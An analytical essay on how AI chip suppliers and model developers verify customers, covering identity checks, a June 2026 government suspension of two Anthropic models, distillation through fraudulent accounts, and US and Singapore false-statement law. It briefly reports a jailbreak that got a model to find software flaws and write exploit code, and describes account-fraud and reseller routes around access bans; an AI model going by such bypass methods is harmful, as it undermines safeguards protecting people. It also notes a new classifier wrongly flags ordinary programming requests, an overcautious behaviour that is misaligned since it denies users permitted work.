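This test differs from the one BIS uses for chips. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a start-up in Singapore, they hold 60% together, so on a natural reading Anthropic's terms exclude the start-up. Under BIS's test, it may have no Chinese parent, since its headquarters are in Singapore and none of the three controls it. A customer could therefore truthfully answer "no" under BIS's test and still be ineligible for Claude.

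Anthropic did not say in its announcement how it would check ownership. A company register can reveal a subsidiary that lists its Chinese parent, but not an arrangement like Larkfield's. For cyber access, Anthropic also considers the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force an organisation to hand over access. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask about ownership and to reject an applicant whose answers leave them unsure.

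The table compares the programmes. The published consequence for all three of Anthropic's cyber tiers is loss of some or all of the special access.

| Programme | What the customer states | What gets checked, and by whom | What can follow a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisation verification | Legal name, address, official number, activities or intended use | OpenAI may consult official registers and match an ID to a selfie | Refusal, though existing access continues |
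| OpenAI, cyber access for individuals | Identity | OpenAI requires ID and KYC checks, and a hardware key | Refusal or loss of cyber access |
| OpenAI, cyber access for organisations | Who they are and how they will use the models | OpenAI reviews the form, the applicant's ID and basic company information | Material breach, suspension without refund, legal action |
| Anthropic, identity verification | Identity, and company details for organisations | Persona collects the ID and selfie; Anthropic can review the record | Failed verification, or a ban if the account broke Anthropic's terms |
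| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security work and basic security controls | Anthropic verifies the person or business | Narrower access or removal |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same, plus background checks and, for in-house and government teams, prior approval of each test | Anthropic also reviews the track record | Narrower access or removal |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and why a lower tier won't do | Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | Narrower access or removal |
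| Anthropic, ownership bar | Acceptance of terms that exclude companies controlled from unsupported regions | Anthropic has announced no method | Breach of the terms |

### Contract and law

No general US law appears to require a developer to verify its users' identities. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which it has not finalized, would apply only to cloud providers. Sanctions law still gives developers a reason to find out who their customers are. Anthropic lists legal obligations among its reasons for verifying identity, along with preventing abuse and enforcing its policies.

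The checks therefore rest mainly on contract. Under Anthropic's service terms, its trusted-access programmes are optional and it can withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion. A developer can tighten its questions quickly. Anthropic replaced a single level of cyber access with three in October 2026, without waiting for a regulator. But a customer who lies mainly risks losing the account and being sued, unless the lie also breaks a law against fraud or the evasion of export controls. An honest applicant who is turned down has little recourse. OpenAI, for instance, says that nobody can manually override a failed verification and that it won't give further details of the decision.

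### The suspension of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included its own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone.

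*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the models, according to an Axios report cited in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026). This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to a law firm's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026).

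The government's reasons are known mostly from Anthropic, which says the letter gave no details. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same and the finding didn't justify recalling a product. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment.

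On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance. On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is believable, even though Anthropic already had an identity check. Anthropic said in June that the check typically took less than five minutes, but it accepted driving licences, which many foreigners living in the United States hold. A passport would have been better evidence of citizenship, although a person can hold two. US export rules ordinarily treat permanent residents like citizens, and Anthropic's account does not make clear whether the directive did. In any case, Anthropic could not have collected passports that Friday evening from the hundreds of millions of users it said it had.

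Anthropic could have asked each user to tick a box confirming American citizenship, which would have been quicker. But the directive, as Anthropic describes it, covered every foreign national, including those who would tick the box falsely. The company would have been relying on the honesty of users who wanted to regain access to the model and faced little obvious risk if they lied.

Business customers posed a harder problem, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Suppose a Texas insurer had built Fable 5 into its claims system. Anthropic would have had a contract with the insurer but couldn't have told from a request whether the clerk behind it was American or Canadian. The insurer would have had to find out and vouch for its staff. The law firm warns in its analysis that automated agents and internal tools raise the same difficulty, because an employee can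 use a controlled model through them without logging in to it.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have verified passports and gradually let Americans back in. It has not publicly explained why it didn't. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June, in some versions with nationality checks, but withdrew the claim on 22 June because it could not substantiate it.

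On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

The published terms concern the model and Anthropic's cooperation with the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now wrongly flags more ordinary programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not announce any nationality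 check or citizenship statement for users. The episode began with a weakness in the safeguards, which Anthropic could fix without learning more about its customers.

### Privacy objections

Identity checks require customers to hand over sensitive documents, and some object. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant complained that OpenAI did not disclose how long it kept the data or which databases it consulted. OpenAI's help page now mentions business-registration and tax records, but it gives no retention period. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI says it needs the information to confirm users' eligibility and cannot make exceptions.

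Anthropic, replying in more detail, says that it collects the minimum it needs, does not train models on identity data and never shares the data for marketing. Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic staff can still open the records through Persona, for example to review an appeal, and both companies may have to disclose data if they receive a valid legal demand. Users therefore have to trust both companies and their security.

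Anthropic has also changed its assurances. In June 2026 it said on its help page that Persona had to delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic and the law. By November it had removed that sentence. The page now says that Anthropic decides how long to keep the data, and it refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. Neither version gives a number of days. The change may be only editorial, but critics most want to know how long the data is stored, because a stolen face scan is harder to replace than a stolen password.

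In its privacy policy of 8 July 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that templates of a user's facial geometry may count as biometric data in some jurisdictions, which often brings stricter legal duties. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that the policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans and that business customers have separate terms.

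The companies can fairly answer that verified identities help investigators after an attack. But the person who gives up her privacy may not be the one in charge. Larkfield's director would have to provide her passport and a face scan, even though the engineers in Shenzhen would provide nothing.

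## Which customer statements can be checked

Larkfield Trading's director can prove her name in a few minutes, but she can't prove what her company will do with 1,000 chips over the next six months, because it hasn't happened yet. Most statements that suppliers collect are harder to check than a name and easier to check than future use. The export rules for AI chips depend mainly on ownership and use, which are among the hardest to check. The table ranks the statements from easiest to hardest to test on the day the customer signs.

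| Statement | How far a supplier can test it | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mostly | Passport, live photograph, company register | Whether the person acts for someone else |
| Payment | Mostly | A transfer that clears, the name on the account | Where the money came from |
| Location | Partly | Registered address, internet address, telephone number | Where the users sit |
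| Beneficial owner and ultimate parent | Poorly, unless a reliable register exists | Share records, the customer's declaration | Anyone the papers leave out |
| Purpose | Hardly at all | Past work, a business plan, the fit between the order and the business | What the customer intends |
| Later resale and future conduct | Hardly at all | Contract promises, reputation | Everything after the signature |

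### Identity, payment and location

A supplier can check identity well because governments issue passports and keep company registers, and the supplier only has to match a face, a name and a number against them. Forged papers exist, but a hidden owner doesn't need them if someone with genuine papers signs instead, as Larkfield's director does.

A cleared transfer shows that a bank account exists and usually whose name is on it. It also suggests that a bank has checked the customer, though the check may not have been thorough. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies (companies with no real business) and emailed all the world's internationally connected banks to ask for accounts. Some of the companies showed obvious signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks treated the two groups almost alike, both in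 offering accounts and in identifying the owners. They also responded little to the amount of money on offer, so the researchers suspected that bank staff were following routine rather than weighing risk against profit. A cloud provider that receives money from a Kuala Lumpur bank therefore shouldn't assume that the bank examined Larkfield closely.

Location is harder to establish. A supplier can confirm a company's registered address, but the staff may work elsewhere. A provider can also log the IP address a customer connects from, but a user in one country can connect through a machine in another. Working hours sometimes reveal that a user is far away, but they would not in Larkfield's case because Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are in the same time zone.

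### Who owns the customer

A customer's ownership is easy to check when nobody is hiding it. Listed companies publish their large shareholders, and honest subsidiaries name their parents. Ownership is harder to check when the register lists only the legal owner (the person whose name is on the shares), as it does for Larkfield.

How easily a company's owner can stay hidden depends partly on the firms that set up companies for clients. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these firms in a field experiment, posing as 21 invented consultants and sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find the real owner of any company. The researchers argue that, in practice, governments can do this only if the firm that formed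 the company asked for proof of identity.

Each email requested a confidential company and gave lower taxes and limited liability as the reasons. Most versions also asked which identity documents the firm would need. In the plain version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The researchers assigned the other versions at random, so that any difference in the replies beyond chance would come from the wording:

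- The corruption version came from a consultant on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption.
- The terrorism version came from a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- One version mentioned the FATF's identification rule, and another added that breaking it could bring legal penalties.
- For American firms, the penalty version named the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, as the enforcer.
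- One version offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. The table gives the main results as percentages of the emails sent.

| Email | Sent | Offered a company without ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | No reply |
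|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, plain | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| International, rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| International, penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| International, extra payment | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| International, corruption | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| International, terrorism | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
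| US, plain | 829 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 72.6 |
| US, rule mentioned | 549 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 76.0 |
| US, IRS penalties mentioned | 553 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 79.9 |
| US, corruption | 533 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 78.2 |
| US, terrorism | 557 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Mentioning the rule made little difference in either sample. Mentioning penalties made no statistically significant difference to the share of international firms that offered an anonymous company. In the United States, however, naming the IRS cut the share of firms offering one from 11.1% to 7.6%, a significant drop. The summary of *Global Shell Games* is therefore too sweeping for the United States when it concludes that telling firms about the rules made them no more likely to comply, even with penalties mentioned.

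However, the American firms asked for identification in about 2% of cases whether or not the email mentioned the IRS, and fewer of them answered when it did. Among those that replied, 41% offered an anonymous company in response to the plain email and 38% in response to the one that mentioned the IRS. The threat seems to have led some firms to avoid the customer without changing how the rest did business.

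It is usually hard to tell why a firm didn't reply. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to the firms that had never replied, more than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the additional failures to reply when an email mentioned the IRS were probably a response to the threat.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a more detailed analysis of the international emails, found a similar pattern in tax havens. Mentioning penalties cut full compliance there from 39.8% to 23.6%, while the share of firms that did not reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Some firms that would otherwise have asked for certified papers apparently dropped the customer instead. In rich countries, mentioning the rule or the penalties did not significantly change the replies.

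The experiment is limited evidence about whether threats deter. The warning came from a stranger asking for secrecy, and the FATF writes standards for governments and does not inspect company-formation firms. A letter from a regulator might have worked better. The warning also went to sellers, so the results don't show whether customers lie less when a form mentions prison.

The results are more useful for judging how far a supplier can trust company papers. On average, a customer had to email about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer of an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the whole US sample, only ten replies asked for certified identification. On this evidence, a customer registered in Delaware is a greater risk than one registered in the Cayman Islands, although a cloud provider may feel more at ease with the Delaware customer.

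Malaysian firms did well, ranking ninth among the countries that received at least 25 emails. But the experiment measured only whether firms asked for identification, and asking would not have exposed Larkfield as a front.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the share of emails that brought an offer to set up a company without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that brought a request for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but the figures show no improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

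### Ownership registers and the US cutback

Several governments responded to anonymous companies by setting up registers of beneficial owners. A register helps a supplier only if somebody checks the entries, because an unchecked entry just repeats the customer's own statement. Britain's register required no proof when Findley and colleagues examined it in 2022. Its listed owners included a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven", though most false names are more plausible.

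The United States has now largely stopped collecting information on companies' beneficial owners. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report it to FinCEN, but the bureau exempted American companies in an interim rule in March 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August 2026 that the exemption would be permanent. The final rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

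Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must now report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Even they don't have to report owners who are US persons, as Morrison Foerster explains in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported. It will coordinate this one-time deletion with the National Archives, according to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*.

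The exemption depends on where the company was formed, so a Delaware company does not have to report its owner even if that owner is in Shenzhen. Larkfield would not have had to report under the original law either, because it is a Malaysian company that has not registered in any U.S. state.

The Treasury's decision to stop collecting ownership information from American companies hurts cloud providers less than it hurts investigators. FinCEN never opened its database to the public, so a provider could not have searched it, but the provider could have asked a Delaware customer for a copy of its filing and compared that with the sign-up form. The decision comes as the Commerce Department is asking chip exporters to trace foreign parent companies.

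### Purpose, resale and future conduct

A customer's stated purpose is a claim about intent, so a provider can test only whether it is plausible. If Larkfield says that it is building a customer-service model for Malaysian retailers, the provider can ask for the name of a retailer to call and ask why the job needs 1,000 H100s for six months. Good answers show that a retail project exists or could exist, but not that it will use the chips.

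Statements about resale are no easier to check. When the customer signs, it has not yet resold anything, so a contract clause against resale records only a promise. Later evidence can also be ambiguous, because a software company with 50 clients and an unauthorised reseller with 50 customers may both send requests from many places through one account.

A provider can't check a statement about future conduct until that conduct begins, and even then may be unable to see it. Customers have good reasons to keep their work private from providers. A hospital may rent chips to analyse patients' scans, and a bank doesn't want a cloud company's staff to read its lending models. Contracts and privacy law often restrict what a provider may look at.

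Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, uses encryption and isolated memory to hide a customer's code and data from the provider, even while the chips are processing them. The provider can still count the chips, measure how long they run and see how much data goes in and out. From those figures it may be able to guess that a customer is training a large model, but it can't tell whose model it is or what it is for.

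This protection is valuable to honest customers, but a provider can't offer it to the hospital and also expect to read the workload of anyone who seems suspicious. The provider can withhold it from customers it doesn't trust, but then it has to decide whom to trust from the answers on the form.

### The fraudulent accounts of 2026

Developers can see what customers ask their models, but Anthropic says customers have still deceived it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

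Anthropic says the companies got around its ban on Chinese customers by buying access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The totals work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Groups of accounts shared payment methods, sent requests in coordinated patterns and concentrated on the same few abilities, such as programming. Anthropic linked the campaigns to particular companies using internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. Anthropic says the technical details in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under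 way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

This is strong evidence that clicking to accept a supplier's terms does not stop a determined customer. It is weaker evidence about document checks, because Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts had gone through one. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all three. It also built new detection systems and began sharing technical evidence with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, but it did not announce a lawsuit.

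On 12 February, OpenAI had reported similar problems with DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a letter to a House of Representatives committee. The letter described networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns that month.

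In September, the US government made the same accusation in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three companies. It said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and notes that none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI industry depends on copying.

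China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's claims when TechInformed covered them in February.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the account records, and it had an interest in the conclusion. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company presented the campaigns as an argument for the chip export controls it has long supported. The advisory somewhat supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data.

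Critics also question whether the copying was wrong. The technique, called distillation, is standard among American developers, who use it on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and normal practice begins. Computer Weekly points out that the accusers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. These objections concern the copying and don't excuse a customer who gave false details to open an account, as Anthropic alleges thousands did.

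## When a false statement is a crime

Anthropic alleges that customers gave false details to open thousands of accounts. That broke its terms, but it wasn't necessarily a crime. American law has no general offence of lying to a supplier, so prosecutors must show that the lie interfered with something the law protects, such as a federal agency's work, the export-control system or somebody's property. Singapore has a broader offence that covers many lies told to get goods or services.

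### Lies that reach the government

The main federal law against lying to the government is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Statements or entries generally*. It makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. The Sixth Circuit's *Introduction to False Statements Instructions* has separate jury instructions for concealing a material fact, making a false statement and using a false document.

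A statement is material if it could naturally influence the decision it is meant for, even if it didn't. The Supreme Court used this test in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995). The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that "willfully" means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful.

A false statement can be a crime even if the person makes it to a private company rather than an official. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor hid a criminal conviction on a security form, which his employer sent to the Defense Department. He argued that he hadn't known the form would go there, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved. The form had warned him that a false answer could lead to prosecution under section 1001.

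Some chip sales closely resemble that case. If a Chinese buyer of H200-class chips deliberately leaves a military laboratory off its list of remote users, the exporter passes the incomplete list to BIS, which decides whether to grant the licence.

Section 1001 is harder to apply if the supplier keeps the customer's answer in its own files. Under *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a matter is within an agency's jurisdiction if the agency has power to exercise authority in the situation. Prosecutors could argue that the November 2026 rule gives BIS that power over a data centre's customer records, because exporters must obtain them. The customer could reply that BIS's authority over rented computing power is disputed and that no official was deciding anything. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

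The rules on exporting weapons avoid much of the problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*, a false statement in an export control document counts as made within federal jurisdiction for the purposes of section 1001. FindLaw's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts* lists purchase orders and "nontransfer and use" certificates among these documents. BIS's provision on false statements has no equivalent sentence for AI chips.

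Section 1001 contains no language on whether it applies abroad. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of American citizens who had planned, outside the country, to defraud a government-owned company. Lower courts have generally applied the same reasoning to false statements made abroad to American officials. A foreign customer's statement to a foreign data centre is very different from the conduct in those cases.

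### The export-control offence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 deals more directly with lies passed along a supply chain. Its *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, forbids anyone to make a false or misleading statement to a federal official, directly or "indirectly through any other person". The statement must be connected with an export-control investigation, export documents or reports, or the export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* has nearly the same wording at 15 CFR 764.2(g). Both provisions closely fit a buyer who gives a server maker a false name for the end user, knowing that the server maker will repeat it in its export papers.

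In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a law against false statements to certain financial institutions did not cover statements that were misleading but true. Larkfield Trading's director could truthfully say that she is the company's only registered shareholder. Prosecutors would have trouble calling that statement false, but it is misleading if she was asked who controls the company.

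The regulation may also cover trivial lies. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* argues that the regulation requires materiality only for concealing or falsifying facts, not for making a false statement. On that reading, BIS could in theory fine someone for telling an investigator that the sky is purple.

A person who breaks these rules wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The defendant must know that the conduct is unlawful but usually does not have to know which regulation forbids it. A court can also order the defendant to forfeit the goods and the proceeds. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. The maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $30 million sale of servers, that would be $60 million.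 BIS can also bar a company from buying or handling American-controlled goods.

Prosecutors still have to connect the lie to an official and to an export. A server maker that concludes it doesn't need a licence may keep the customer's statement without sending it to BIS. The customer could then argue that it made no statement to an official, even indirectly. But the same section also forbids evading the export rules, causing someone else to break them, and buying goods knowing that a violation is about to occur. Prosecutors can bring those charges without proving that an official received the lie, and would use the signed attestation as evidence.

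These offences can apply to foreigners because the controls stay with the chips after export. If someone in Malaysia lies to transfer a controlled server to a Chinese company, the transfer can violate American law even if nobody involved is American. The Act lets BIS investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", but an American court normally cannot start a trial until the defendant is in the country, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

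### Wire fraud when the customer pays in full

Wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. § 1343, is a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, using an interstate or international communication such as an email. The defendant must intend to defraud. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. Since the victim can be a private company, wire fraud is the natural charge for a lie on a supplier's form. But dishonest chip buyers usually pay the full price, so their lawyers can argue the seller lost nothing.

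That defence worked in a case very similar to today's chip smuggling. Werner Bruchhausen's companies bought American technology after assuring the manufacturers that it would stay in the United States, then shipped it to the Soviet bloc. In *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reversed his wire-fraud convictions. The manufacturers had been paid, and the court found that their interest in where the products went after the sale was not property.

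The Supreme Court narrowed wire fraud in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Louis Ciminelli's construction company had helped rig the bidding for a $750 million development project in Buffalo, New York. Prosecutors argued that the victim had lost its right to valuable information for making an economic decision. The Court held unanimously that this right is not property under the wire fraud statute. Prosecutors therefore can't convict a chip buyer of wire fraud merely by showing that the seller didn't know the real end user when it decided to sell.

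*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) gave prosecutors a better argument. Stamatios Kousisis and his company had won contracts to paint public structures in Philadelphia. The contracts required them to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, and they falsely said they would. The business they used only passed paperwork along for a fee. Although they did the painting properly, the Court upheld their convictions because they had used the lie to obtain the state's money. Prosecutors did not have to show an intent to cause economic loss.

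*Kousisis* applies well to a false end-user statement. The buyer lies to obtain servers, which are property, and paying full price is no longer a complete defense. The decision undermines most of the reasoning in *Bruchhausen*, although the facts differ because Kousisis took money from a customer, while a chip buyer takes goods from a seller.

The lie must still be material, and *Kousisis* did not settle exactly what that means. The end-user statement clearly matters if a server maker's contract makes it a condition of sale and the company turns away buyers whose answers are unacceptable. But if its sales staff file the forms unread, the defence can argue that the company would have made the sale even if the buyer had told the truth. A supplier's carelessness can therefore weaken the case against someone who lied to it.

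Rented computing power raises another difficulty because the customer uses the chips temporarily and never owns them. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted that employees' time and labour can be property if obtaining them is the object of the fraud. Prosecutors could argue the same about a machine's time or a model's answers, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question for cloud compute that a customer paid for in full.

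Several appeals courts have held that the wire fraud statute does not apply to conduct entirely abroad. They treat a case as domestic if the defendant's use of American communications was central to the scheme. In *United States v. Hussain* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a British finance chief who had deceived Hewlett-Packard about his company's accounts, partly because the scheme used communications with California. The statute could therefore cover a customer in Kuala Lumpur who sends a false form to California. If she sends it to a data centre in Johor instead, prosecutors would need to find some other American communication that was central to the fraud.

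### Declarations under penalty of perjury

The words "under penalty of perjury" above a customer's signature have legal effect under 28 U.S.C. § 1746 only if a federal law or rule requires or permits a sworn statement on the subject. An ordinary cloud sign-up form doesn't meet that condition, so a customer who lies on one probably doesn't commit federal perjury, even if the form includes those words.

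If Congress or BIS validly required such a declaration, the general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, would apply. It provides up to five years in prison for anyone who wilfully signs a material statement they do not believe. It expressly covers declarations signed outside the United States, but these must refer to perjury under the laws of the United States.

Perjury is hard to prove. Under the general statute, prosecutors need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and independent supporting evidence. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an answer isn't perjury if it is literally true, even if the witness meant it to mislead. A perjury warning on a form that asks only for "shareholders" would therefore do little about Larkfield's hidden owner. The form would have to ask whether anyone else controls the company or benefits from it.

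### Singapore's fraud offence

Singapore's offence covers lies to private companies more simply. Section 424B of its Penal Code applies to anyone who "fraudulently or dishonestly" makes a false representation in connection with a contract for goods or services. It also covers failing to disclose information that the law requires to be disclosed. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

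The government created section 424B, and section 424A for fraud not directly connected with such contracts, partly because of the LIBOR scandal, in which banks submitted false figures that influenced interest rates around the world. It was hard to prove which victims had relied on those figures. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023), prosecutors therefore don't have to show that anyone was deceived. Under the Penal Code 1871's *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position*, the representation also need not be material. A seller's failure to read the end-user statement would therefore be a much smaller problem for prosecutors in Singapore than in California.

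Singapore delayed section 424B until 28 July 2023, more than three years after section 424A. Rajah &amp; Tann Asia (2023) say the government first wanted people to have a way to recover small losses, such as those from online shopping. It did not want every disappointed buyer to treat a dispute as a crime. The ministry says the offence excludes genuine business mistakes and contractual disputes without fraud or dishonesty.

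Prosecutors have since applied section 424B to server purchases. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes charges over allegedly false claims to Dell's Singapore branch that the buyer would be the end user. A court may read the section differently than prosecutors do. A buyer who paid in full might argue that it intended no wrongful gain or loss. Singapore's criminal law is also mostly territorial, so a lie told entirely in Malaysia would probably fall outside it.

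### Four lies compared

The table applies these offences to four lies, assuming the customer knew the answer was false when giving it. It omits perjury because none of the four suppliers normally collects a declaration that federal law requires or permits the customer to swear.

| Lie | Section 1001 | Export-control offence | Wire fraud | Singapore's section 424B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false end user, given to a server maker | Strong if the server maker repeats it in a federal filing | Strong, and the clearest fit of all | Strong since *Kousisis* | Strong if the buyer makes the statement in Singapore |
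| A false owner, given to a foreign data centre | Untested unless the answer reaches BIS | Strong if the data centre passes the answer on to obtain chips; untested for a rental alone | Untested, and needs an American communication | Plausible if the customer makes the statement in Singapore |
| A false purpose, given to a US cloud provider with chips in the US | Weak, because no agency normally receives it | Weak, because no chip leaves the country | Possible, if computing time counts as property | Needs a link to Singapore |
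| A false nationality or profession, given to a model developer | Weak, unless the government reviews the application | Weak, unless BIS has restricted access to the model | Possible but untested | Needs a link to Singapore |

Larkfield's lie about its owner belongs in the second row. If the data centre relies on the lie when it tells a server maker that it has no Chinese customers, and the server maker then ships more H100s, the lie has helped to bring about an export. If the data centre only rents out chips it already has, the case depends on BIS's claim that giving a restricted tenant access is an in-country transfer. A defendant would quote BIS's earlier advice to the contrary. That advice would also make it harder to prove that the defendant knew the lie was unlawful.

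The export-control offence could still apply if a customer lies to an American cloud provider about certain especially dangerous work. The Act also covers lies connected with restricted activities of Americans, such as support for foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. A customer who disguises a missile project as weather forecasting is therefore in much more legal danger than one who hides a commercial chatbot.

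Lies to model developers are the least tested of the four. Someone who falsely claims to be a penetration tester to unlock a model's cyber abilities has told a material lie, because the developer would otherwise refuse. Prosecutors would still have to show that the access is property. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation, might also apply, but it is unclear whether permission obtained by lying counts as authorisation.

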